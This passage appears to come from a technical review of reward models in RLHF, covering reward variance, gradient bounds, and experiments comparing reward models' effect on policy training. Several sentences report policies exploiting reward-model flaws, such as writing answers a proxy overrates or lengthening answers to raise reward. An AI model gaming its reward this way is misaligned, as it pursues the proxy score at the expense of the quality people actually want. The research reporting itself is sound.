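Theory offers some support there as well. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that any reward with the correct ranking leads to a KL-regularized optimum that improves on the starting policy in ground-truth reward. A short calculation shows why. The optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight $w(y)=e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, whose average under the starting policy is 1. The change in average quality is therefore

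$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_G]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r_G]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(w,\,r_G).$$

If the ranking is correct, $w$ rises whenever $r_G$ does, so the covariance cannot be negative at any reward scale or for any $\beta$. But the improvement can be tiny. For example, if two answers are equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.001, and $\beta=0.1$, the probability of the better answer rises from 50% to 50.25%.

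That proof assumes a policy that can give any probability to any answer. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, study policies with fewer parameters than actions, in a single situation and with exact gradients. In their examples, a policy with two parameters chooses among four actions worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. They prove that ordinary policy gradient eventually settles on the best action if some weighted sum of the policy's features ranks the actions correctly and no action's features dominate another's in a particular sense. Neither condition depends on the size of the rewards, so any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards leads to the same final action.

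Mei and colleagues' result concerns where training ends, and reaching that point can take very long. One of their runs used 8.5 million updates. The result also depends on the algorithm. In one of their examples, natural policy gradient, a variant that fits the rewards by least squares at every step, settles on an action worth 8 when the best action is worth 9. In a repeat of the calculation with the best action worth 40, which leaves the ranking unchanged, the same algorithm settles on the best action.

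In reinforcement learning on language models, the ranking is enough only under demanding conditions: there is no KL penalty, the policy can learn each prompt's answer without disturbing its answers to other prompts, and training continues until the policy writes the top-scoring answer every time. If that answer is unique, every reward function with the same ranking leads to the same final policy. If several answers tie for first place, the final average reward is still the same, but the policy may divide its probability among them differently.

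Developers usually stop well before that point. Razin and colleagues note that policy gradient training commonly makes only a few passes over the prompts, because optimizing an imperfect reward for too long eventually lowers the ground-truth reward. Reward gaps then help shape the final policy, partly by changing how quickly it improves during training.

### Reinforcement learning on percentiles

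A developer can make reinforcement learning depend only on the ranking by replacing each answer's reward with its percentile $u$ among the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. Balashankar and colleagues estimate $u$ by sampling 100 answers to each training prompt from the starting policy and counting how many the new answer outscores. Applying a strictly increasing function to the reward model's scores doesn't change that count.

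The experiment used the percentiles as rewards for PPO, with Google's PaLM-2 S as the language model. A larger model judged the win rate, which is how often the trained policy's answer beats the starting policy's. In two dialogue tests, training on percentiles gave higher win rates at a given KL divergence than the alternatives, including PPO on the raw rewards. On summarization, it matched the best alternative. In this experiment, discarding the gaps between raw rewards did no harm and apparently helped.

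Even when rewards are converted to percentiles, the developer still has to decide how much each step up the ranking is worth. Using $\log u$ as the reward turns the KL-regularized optimum into $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,u(y)^{1/\beta}$, up to normalization. This is the best-of-n formula with $n=1/\beta+1$, so $\beta=0.1$ corresponds to picking the best of 11 answers. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses this correspondence. Using $u$ or $e^{10u}$ as the reward gives different policies, although all three functions rank answers identically. In calculations by Balashankar and colleagues for a model that users will run with best-of-4 sampling, $e^{10u}$ worked better than both $u$ and $\log u$.

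The percentile $u$ also runs from 0 to 1 on every prompt, so training on it can give the same range of rewards to a prompt where the answers differ only in wording and to one where the worst answers recommend a fatal dose of a medicine. That suits a developer who wants to maximize the win rate, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. A developer who wants to maximize average quality needs to know how much worse the fatal answers are, and a ranking does not contain that information.

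## Why low reward variance slows training

Reward variance measures how much rewards differ among the answers that the policy is likely to write. Policy gradient updates depend on these differences. If a reward model scores all the likely answers nearly the same, training changes the policy very slowly, even if the reward model ranks every possible answer correctly.

### Reward variance as an average gap

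For a prompt $x$, the reward variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's answers, and $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples. Expanding the last square gives $2\,\mathbb{E}[r^2]-2\bar r^2$, which is twice the variance. The reward variance is therefore half the average squared gap between two of the policy's own answers. Each gap counts as often as the policy writes that pair, so a large gap between two answers that it almost never writes adds almost nothing.

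Multiplying all rewards by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$, so a reward model's variance depends partly on its scale. Razin and colleagues therefore put reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances.

### The gradient is at most one standard deviation long

The link to training is easiest to see for a single prompt and a policy with a separate adjustable number, or logit, $\theta_i$ for each answer. Researchers call this a tabular policy. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

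$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

A small increase in $\theta_i$ raises $\pi_i$ by $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ times the increase, and lowers every other $\pi_j$ by $\pi_i\pi_j$ times the increase. The average reward $\bar r=\sum_j\pi_j r_j$ therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\bar r}{\partial\theta_i}=\pi_i r_i-\pi_i\sum_j\pi_j r_j=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)=\pi_i A_i.$$

Each component of the gradient is an answer's probability times its advantage. An answer has little influence if its reward is close to the average or if the policy rarely writes it. The length of the whole gradient satisfies

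$$\sqrt{\sum_i\pi_i^2A_i^2}\;\le\;\sum_i\pi_i|A_i|\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_i\pi_iA_i^2}.$$

The first inequality holds because a vector is never longer than the sum of its components' absolute values. The second holds because an average of absolute values never exceeds the root mean square. The last expression is the reward's standard deviation, so a low reward variance guarantees a small gradient.

With a KL penalty, the same derivation applies to the penalized reward $r_i-\beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i})$. The penalty is zero for every answer at the start of training, so the reward in the first update comes only from the reward model.

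### Four answers with the same ranking and range

Suppose a policy can write four answers, and two reward models score them as follows. The gradient columns give each answer's probability times its advantage.

| Answer | Probability | Model 1: reward | Model 1: gradient | Model 2: reward | Model 2: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3505 | 0 | −0.0050 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.0897 | 0.01 | 0.0000 |
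| C | 0.199 | 2 | 0.2585 | 0.02 | 0.0020 |
| D | 0.001 | 3 | 0.0023 | 3 | 0.0030 |

Both models rank the answers identically, and both give rewards ranging from 0 to 3. But with Model 1, the reward variance is about 0.614 and the gradient norm is about 0.445, while with Model 2 they are about 0.009 and 0.006. Rescaling the rewards to a common range would not change these values, since the ranges already match.

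Model 2 separates D from the rest by almost 3 points, but the policy produces D only once in a thousand answers. Pairs that include D make up 0.2% of all sampled pairs but account for 99% of Model 2's variance. The gradient is even smaller than this low variance suggests, with a length about one-fifteenth of Model 2's standard deviation of 0.095. This is because a rare answer contributes to the variance in proportion to its probability, but to the squared gradient length in proportion to the square of its probability.

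Training is much slower with Model 2 than with Model 1. Suppose Model 1's scores are also the ground-truth rewards, so the policy starts with an average ground-truth reward of 0.70. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient ascent with very small steps, this average reaches 1.5 after about 4 units of time with Model 1 and about 240 with Model 2. One unit of time corresponds to 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01.

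Gradient flow uses the exact gradient, but a real training run has to estimate it from sampled answers. With one sampled answer and the true average reward as the baseline, the typical error of the estimate is 0.50 for Model 1 and 0.11 for Model 2. Averaging over $n$ answers divides the error by $\sqrt n$, so reducing it to the size of the gradient takes one or two answers for Model 1 and about 326 for Model 2.

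Multiplying Model 2's rewards by a constant doesn't fix this, because it enlarges the gradient and the error equally, so the number of answers needed stays at 326. Razin and colleagues warn that scaling up low-variance rewards amplifies noise, and report that doing so did not change the trends in preliminary experiments. Like adjusting $\beta$, multiplying the rewards can correct their scale but not the relative gaps between them, which are Model 2's problem.

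*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that, even with exact gradients, if two reward functions differ only on a set of answers that has low enough probability under the starting policy, training on either one produces nearly the same policy up to a chosen time $T$. The permitted probability shrinks very quickly as $T$ grows. For a tabular policy with rewards between −1 and 1, keeping the two policies within one percentage point of each other up to $T=1$ requires an initial probability below about one in two million. Over a long enough run, a rare answer with a high reward can still end up with most of the probability, as D does under Model 2.

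### The bound for language models

A language model writes an answer token by token and uses the same parameters for every token and every prompt, so changing one answer's probability also changes others. The connection between variance and gradient survives in a weaker form. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for rewards between −1 and 1,

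$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\bar r(x)\rVert\le 6\,L\,J\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}.$$

Here $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward, $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $J$ is the most the next-token logits can change per unit change in the parameters.

The exponent 2/3 comes from splitting the answers into two groups. Answers whose reward lies within $c$ of the average contribute at most $2LJc$ to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining answers have total probability at most $\sigma^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4LJ\sigma^2/c^2$. Choosing $c=\sigma^{2/3}$ makes the sum $6LJ\sigma^{2/3}$.

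A shorter argument gives a tighter bound than the published one. The gradient is the average of $A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the norm of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is at most $2LJ$. The average absolute advantage is at most the reward's standard deviation $\sigma$, so the gradient's norm is at most $2LJ\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.001$, this bound is $0.002\,LJ$, while the published bound is $0.06\,LJ$.

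Neither bound depends on the average reward. A policy can write bad answers to a prompt and still get almost no gradient if all its likely answers are about equally bad. According to Razin and colleagues, this tends to happen when developers try to reverse one of the model's existing behaviors, or when the task's text is unlike the text the model first trained on.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given correct answer, does not have this problem. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.001 and reward 1, and every other answer has reward −1. For a tabular policy, the policy gradient on the correct answer's logit is 0.002. The gradient of the supervised objective, the log probability of the correct answer, is 0.999. For linear models with a small learning rate and inputs that do not interfere with one another, Razin and colleagues prove that the time to learn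 the correct answer grows at least like $1/\sigma^2$ with reinforcement learning but at most like $\ln(1/\sigma)$ with supervised training. They also saw the slowdown in small classification tasks with exact gradients, so failing to sample good answers cannot fully explain it.

The 2023 result extends to PPO, which collects answers from a fixed copy of the policy and then makes several updates before refreshing the copy. The bound becomes

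$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V_{\mathrm{PPO}}(x)\rVert\le 6LJ\Big(\sigma(x)^{2/3}+\frac{2}{\delta}\,\mathrm{TV}(x)\Big),$$

where $V_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is PPO's training objective, $\delta$ is PPO's limit on the change in an answer's probability, and $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the current policy and the copy give to any set of answers. The distance is zero at the first update after each refresh, so the original bound then applies. It becomes much less informative later. With $\delta=0.2$, a distance of only 0.01 adds 0.1 to the sum in brackets, as much as a standard deviation of 0.03 does.

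Developers usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients. Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts, so the small gradient from a prompt with low reward variance still contributes little compared with those from the other prompts. Raising the learning rate has the same limitation because it enlarges every prompt's contribution by the same factor.

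### From a short gradient to a long training time

A small initial gradient doesn't guarantee slow training, because the gradient could grow quickly after a few updates if the policy starts on a small flat spot next to a steep slope. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues (2025) show that the higher derivatives of the training objective also vanish when the reward variance is low.

Their proof tracks the variance $v$ of the penalized reward, averaged over the training prompts. An update can change this variance only by moving the parameters. The variance changes by at most $2LJv$ per unit of movement, and the speed of movement is the length of the gradient, which is itself at most proportional to $v^{1/3}$. Multiplying the two gives

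$$\frac{dv}{dt}\le 24L^2J^2\,v^{4/3},\qquad\text{so}\qquad v(t)\le\frac{v(0)}{\big(1-8L^2J^2\,v(0)^{1/3}\,t\big)^3}.$$

The KL penalty enters the exact equation for $dv/dt$ only as a term that cannot be positive, so leaving it out keeps the bound valid. The bound stays finite until $t$ reaches $1/(8L^2J^2v(0)^{1/3})$, and before then the parameters can move only a limited distance. The time $t_\Delta$ needed to raise the average reward on any prompt by $\Delta$ therefore satisfies

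$$t_\Delta\ge\frac{C}{8L^2J^2}\,v(0)^{-1/3},$$

where $C$ depends only on $\Delta$ and the KL coefficient. The result holds for every bounded reward function, including the ground-truth reward. If the parameters have hardly moved, the policy writes almost the same answers as before and no measure of quality can have changed much.

Reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this bound on training time tenfold. Repeating the derivation with the tighter gradient bound would change the exponent from −1/3 to −1/2, so the same reduction would raise the bound about 32-fold. Razin and colleagues prove the −1/2 exponent for tabular policies.

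The bound is useless as an estimate of how long a real run takes. For answers of 1,000 tokens, $J=1$, a variance of 0.001 and a gain of 0.1, it gives a minimum of about $10^{-8}$ units of time, far less than a single update at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Even in the four-answer example, where the stronger tabular version applies, the minimum under Model 2 is about 5 units of time, while the true figure is about 240. The theorem shows how the minimum training time grows as the variance falls, but experiments are needed to show whether real training times follow the same pattern.

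### A perfect ranking can lose to an almost entirely wrong one

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still produce arbitrarily low reward variance, which can make training very slow. Razin and colleagues prove this for tabular policies. Their result holds for any starting policy, any set of $N$ possible answers and any gain in ground-truth reward that at least one answer is good enough to provide. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to achieve that gain, while training with another reward model, whose accuracy is at most $2/N$, takes time at most proportional to one over the good answer's starting probability.

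The slow reward model gives almost the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, but ranks them all correctly. The fast one scores the good answer far above the rest and ranks the rest in reverse order. It can be right only on the $N-1$ pairs that include the good answer, out of $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so its accuracy is at most $2/N$, or 0.2% with 1,000 possible answers.

In the four-answer example, a Model 3 could score A, B, C and D as 0.02, 0.01, 3 and 0. It orders only two of the six pairs correctly, C above A and C above B. At the start of training, the average ground-truth reward rises at a rate of 0.210 with Model 3, compared with 0.198 with Model 1 and 0.002 with Model 2. The initial rise is faster with Model 3 than even with Model 1, whose scores are the ground-truth rewards, because Model 3 pushes the policy more strongly from A towards C. This advantage is temporary,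 since a policy trained on Model 3 will settle on C even though D is better.

The full theorem covers almost any two accuracy levels and any way of choosing the test pairs. At nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly. Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy does not inherently make a reward model worse for training. They consider it desirable because it usually makes a policy less likely to raise the proxy reward at the expense of the ground-truth reward.

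The theorem is a limited criticism of accuracy benchmarks because dividing a perfect reward model's scores by a million would also make training extremely slow without changing its accuracy, and developers can easily reverse the scaling. The four-answer example is more troubling because training with Model 2 stays slow even when both models' scores have the same range. The guarantee of fast progress also requires a very small KL coefficient. If the good answer has a probability of 0.01 and the rarest possible answer has a probability of $e^{-1000}$, which is realistic for long texts, the coefficient must be below $10^{-6}$.

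### The better reward model depends on the starting policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Swapping the starting probabilities of C and D in the four-answer example would raise Model 2's variance from 0.009 to 1.43 and its gradient length from 0.006 to 0.59. Model 1 would then have a variance of 1.29 and a gradient length of 0.61, so its initial advantage over Model 2 would almost disappear.

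Razin and colleagues prove this, again for tabular policies. They consider two answers that are both good enough to provide the desired gain, and two reward models. Each reward model gives a high score to a different one of these answers and the same low score to everything else. One group of starting policies writes the first answer fairly often and almost never writes the second, and another group does the reverse. Each reward model achieves the gain in bounded time for the group that writes its high-scoring answer fairly often, but can take arbitrarily long for the other group. All the policies start with the same average ground-truth reward, so the difference is not due to their initial quality.

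A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score therefore cannot identify the best reward model for every policy. The theorem is proved with extreme reward models and policies, and it doesn't show how often the ranking changes with the policy among the reward models developers choose between.

### How far the assumptions reach

All the results on training time assume gradient flow with exact gradients. Sampling probably makes low variance more harmful when the variance comes from rare answers, as the figure of 326 samples for Model 2 suggests. Adam could reduce the harm if every prompt in the training set has low variance, because it would then enlarge the whole update. But if sampling noise dominates the gradient estimate, Adam would mostly enlarge the noise.

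The slowdown is also specific to ordinary policy gradient. For a tabular policy, natural policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to the answer's advantage, without multiplying by its probability, so under Model 2 it would raise D's logit quickly. But in general, this method requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, which for a model with a billion parameters means $10^{18}$ entries. Razin and colleagues consider the method impractical for large language models.

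The lower bound on training time holds for language models in general, but the two comparisons between reward models are proved only for tabular policies. Showing that one reward model trains a policy faster than another requires proving that some training run succeeds quickly, which is very hard for neural networks. Tabular policies also have separate parameters for each prompt, whereas in a real network, updates for other prompts may improve the policy on a low-variance prompt. The general bound allows for this by using the average variance over all the training prompts, so it implies little about a single low-variance prompt when the other prompts have higher variance.

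The bound could also loosen for neural networks if $J$ grew a great deal during training, making the logits more sensitive to each parameter change. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that variance strongly predicted progress in their experiments, which suggests that such growth does not make up for low variance in practice.

### High variance does not guarantee progress

The theorems set a minimum training time when variance is low, but they don't guarantee fast training when it is high. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, gives a lower bound on improvement instead. For REINFORCE, the basic form of policy gradient, it states that the expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

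The strength of this guarantee depends on the constant of proportionality. For a tabular policy, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which is at least the variance times the probability of the rarest answer. That probability is 0.001 in the four-answer example, but for a language model that can write astronomically many answers, it is so close to zero that this version of the guarantee is practically useless. The guarantee also applies only to the reward used for training. A reward model that assigned large random scores would produce a high variance and a large gradient, but training on it would not improve the answers.

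High variance at the start may also disappear during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* compares training on the ground-truth reward with training on a proxy that wrongly gives the lowest score to a mediocre answer the policy is likely to produce. The proxy has lower initial variance but can still lead to the best answer much sooner. Under the ground-truth reward, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre answer, so the variance collapses and progress stalls.

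The same thing eventually happens in the four-answer example. Under Model 1, the policy moves quickly to C, which is worth 2, and after 240 units of time it writes C more than 99% of the time. Under Model 2, the policy improves slowly for most of that period, but the probability of D keeps growing and then rises sharply. At around 245 units, the average ground-truth reward under Model 2 overtakes that under Model 1 and then approaches 3.

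## Experiments on reward variance

The theorems do not establish how much reward variance matters in a real training run. Razin and colleagues studied this in 2023 by comparing prompts under the same reward, and in 2025 by comparing reward models.

### Prompts with almost no reward spread

In the 2023 experiments, Razin and colleagues tested the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and computed the standard deviation of the rewards. In three datasets, many prompts had a standard deviation near zero even though their average reward was low. In one of these datasets, ToTTo, the task is to describe a table in one sentence. Before fine-tuning, the model often continued the text of the prompt instead, and these answers all scored about equally badly.

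Reinforcement learning with PPO had little effect on these prompts. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial standard deviation and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 with reinforcement learning but only 0.05 with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning alone reached an average reward of 0.10 on the training prompts, compared with 0.54 after a preliminary supervised phase. Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher gave even lower rewards. After a shorter supervised phase, with 40% of the updates and 1% of the labeled prompts, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full phase.

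According to *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), most prompts in newer training on problems with checkable answers also have near-zero reward variance, because they are either already easy or still too hard for the policy. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a policy that solves a problem with probability $p$ has a reward variance of $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a problem it solves half the time, and about 0.01 for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time.

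### Six reward models and the ground truth

In their main 2025 experiment, Razin and colleagues compared reward models on a single policy, Pythia-2.8B, which they had first fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. ArmoRM, a public reward model, served as the ground-truth reward. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used 80% of them to train reward models and the remaining 8,284 to train the policy.

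They trained five reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss. The models differed in the share of prompts whose training pair consisted of two answers from the policy itself: 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. The other prompts kept their original UltraFeedback answers, and ArmoRM labeled all the pairs. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its rewards multiplied by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. It ranks every pair of answers to the same prompt correctly, but on those prompts it gives all the answers almost the same score.

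| Reward | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Compressed model | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ground truth (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts. To put the rewards on a common scale, they subtracted the mean of each reward model's 5,000 scores and divided by the standard deviation. The total variance of the scores is then 1, so the reward variance in the table is roughly the share of variance within prompts. For ArmoRM, this share is only about a quarter. The rest is variance between prompts, which a baseline for each prompt removes.

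The compressed model's variance is an average over all prompts. The variance within the compressed half is practically zero, so it must be about 0.22 in the other half, close to the ground truth's 0.256. Training on the compressed model is therefore much like training on the ground truth with half the prompts missing.

The researchers trained the policy using RLOO with two answers per prompt. They ran each configuration three times for up to six epochs, where one epoch covered half of the prompts.

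### What predicted progress

After one epoch, the properties of the six reward models had these correlations with the increase in average reward:

| Property of the reward model | Increase in the reward used for training | Increase in ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.933 | −0.507 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.676 | 0.940 |

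The last row averages the reward variance with a combined on-policy and off-policy accuracy. This average predicts the ground-truth gain best, which fits the theory, in which variance affects how quickly the policy moves and accuracy affects how much of that movement improves the answers.

The correlation of 0.982 is partly due to the units. If two policies shift equally far towards the answers that their reward models prefer, the policy whose reward model has larger gaps between answers will gain more as measured by its own reward model. The ground-truth gains don't have this problem, because ArmoRM measures them all on one scale.

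The compressed model strongly influences the other correlations. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999, so these models cannot show which of the two properties matters. Only the compressed model separates them, because it has perfect accuracy but the lowest variance.

The paper also gives rank correlations, which use only the order of the values. Across all six models, the rank correlation with the ground-truth gain is 0.71 for reward variance and 0.20 for on-policy accuracy. Without the compressed model, it is 0.6 for both. Only one order of the six gains fits all the reported rank correlations. From largest to smallest, it is the 50%, 75%, 100% and 25% models, the compressed model and the 0% model.

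The experiment confirms that a reward model with a perfect ranking can train a policy more slowly than less accurate ones, since the compressed model finished behind four of the five trained models. But it gives little reason to prefer variance to on-policy accuracy for choosing between ordinary reward models. The evidence against off-policy accuracy is stronger, because the 0% model had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five trained models and produced the smallest gain.

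Six reward models are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.834 would run from 0.07 to 0.98 with a sample this small.

### Repeats with a smaller policy

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with Pythia-1B, and in three of the repeats they also changed one other element. The table shows the correlations with the ground-truth gain after one epoch.

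| Setup | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Initial fine-tuning on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Another reward model as ground truth | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Another normalization of the rewards | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

Variance alone is a much weaker predictor here than in the main experiment, while the combined measure does well in three of the four repeats. The exception is the repeat in which the policy was initially fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. In that repeat, the policy's own answers resembled the dataset's, so the share of on-policy pairs made less difference to the reward models. The variances of the five trained models ranged only from 0.685 to 0.755, too narrow a range for variance to predict much.

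The repeat experiment used a different normalization, which divided each reward model's rewards by the square root of their average variance within prompts, so every model started training with the same average variance. The correlations still use the variances from the original normalization. The remaining correlation of 0.279 therefore cannot come from a difference in average variance during training, but it may come from how the variance is distributed over prompts. Under the new normalization, the compressed model has a variance of about 2 on half of the prompts and almost 0 on the rest.

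Replacing ArmoRM with another reward model as the ground truth made little difference to the results, so they do not depend on how ArmoRM in particular scores answers. But both ground-truth models are neural networks trained on preference data. If a policy produces answers that exploit a flaw in such a network, those answers count as an improvement in the experiment.

### Why a proxy beat the ground truth at first

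For roughly the first two epochs, training on a proxy raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground-truth reward itself. The root-mean-square gap between the rewards of two sampled answers was 0.72 under ArmoRM, the ground-truth reward, and 1.05 under the 50% model, the proxy. Both runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, so the KL penalty was weaker relative to the proxy's larger gaps.

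ArmoRM's gaps are small on this scale because most of its variance lies between prompts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found a similar pattern in rewards that add up points from a checklist. With 32 answers per prompt, only 17% and 20% of their variance lay within prompts on two datasets. The five trained proxies had a larger share of their variance within prompts, perhaps partly because their training included a small penalty on the sum of each pair's rewards, which discourages large differences between prompts.

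Some of the proxy's advantage may therefore come from the scale of its rewards. Multiplying ArmoRM's rewards by about 1.5 would give it the same average variance as the 50% model. However, Razin and colleagues report that variance was still linked to progress under the other normalization, which removes differences in average variance.

The advantage did not last with longer training. Under a proxy, the ground-truth reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy learned to write answers that the proxy overrated. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were especially prone to this. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached the same ground-truth reward with less change from the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence. Developers who plan only a short run may therefore prefer a different reward model from those who can train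 for longer.

### Public reward models

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. They trained six policies for two epochs, again using RLOO for training and ArmoRM as the ground truth. The table shows the increase in ground-truth reward, averaged over three runs, with each reward model's RewardBench score in brackets.

| Starting policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
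|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

The best reward model varied with the policy, as the theory allows. A different reward model came first for each of the three smallest policies, although GRM-Gemma-2-2B's lead on Pythia-1B was smaller than the variation between runs. For all three larger policies, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score was best. The clearest exception to the benchmark's ranking was Llama-3.2-1B, where RM-Tulu-V2-8B came first by a wide margin.

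RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it always produced the largest increase in the model's own reward. On Llama-3.2-1B, that reward rose by 0.898, but the ground-truth reward rose by only 0.274, the smallest gain among the four reward models. RM-Gemma-2B's on-policy accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.68, while the other three scored at least 0.70.

Across the four reward models, the correlation between variance and ground-truth gain ranges from −0.56 to 0.23, depending on the policy. The correlation between on-policy accuracy and gain ranges from 0.28 to 0.93 across the six policies. These figures come from only four reward models, and the inaccurate RM-Gemma-2B contributes heavily to them. Still, the pattern differs from that of the main experiment. No public reward model had a variance as low as the compressed model's, and among these four, accuracy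 was the better predictor of gain.

### The runs with GRPO

The researchers also trained the three smallest policies with GRPO. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B produced almost twice the ground-truth gain of GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (0.131 versus 0.067). For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produced a slightly larger gain than GRM-Gemma-2-2B (0.159 versus 0.150). For Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B no longer had a large lead, and all four reward models gave gains between 0.274 and 0.290, with standard deviations of up to 0.029. The best reward model can therefore depend on the algorithm as well as the policy.

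These runs are a poor test of whether larger reward gaps speed up training. With two answers per prompt, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the higher-scoring answer a fixed positive advantage and the other an equal negative one, however far apart their rewards are. Apart from the KL penalty, the update depends only on which answer scored higher. Training with RM-Gemma-2B still produced the largest gain in training reward for all three policies. This supports the suspicion that the link between variance and gains in training reward comes partly from the units of each reward model's scores.

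### Larger tests from 2025 and 2026

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, which shares several authors with the 2025 paper, extends the comparison to 13 public reward models. The researchers trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three times with each reward model. They used RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts and again took ArmoRM as the ground truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in ground-truth reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The paper doesn't report reward variances for these runs, so it doesn't test whether variance would have predicted the results better than accuracy did.

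It does provide much stronger evidence that the best reward model depends on the policy. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 83% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly. For OLMo-2-1B-SFT, it produced the largest gain of the 13 reward models, 0.281. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it lowered the ground-truth reward by 1.945, while each of the other 12 raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. A GPT-4 judge preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of the starting policy less than 1% of the time, so the collapse was not specific to ArmoRM. By contrast, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was among the worst reward models for OLMo-2-1B-SFT but the best for the other three policies.

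Other studies have also found that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts how well the trained policy performs. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out a judgment before choosing an answer, and found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between the models' accuracy on three benchmarks and the performance of the policies trained with them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy using reward models with up to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of chat answers, but a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy. The researchers considered it more important how easily the policy could exploit the reward model. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, for example, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. According to Malik and colleagues, policy performance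 also depends on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family.

Weak correlations with accuracy are consistent with variance having an effect, but they fit these other explanations equally well. A more direct test is to change the variance while keeping the ranking fixed. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) does this by adjusting the rewards of sampled answers without changing their average or order, and reports better results than ordinary GRPO.

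## Centering, scaling and group normalization

Developers usually subtract an average from a reward model's scores, divide them by a standard deviation, or do both before passing them to the optimizer. They can compute the average and standard deviation over a whole batch or over the answers to a single prompt. The table shows how these choices change the scores in a batch of two prompts with four answers each.

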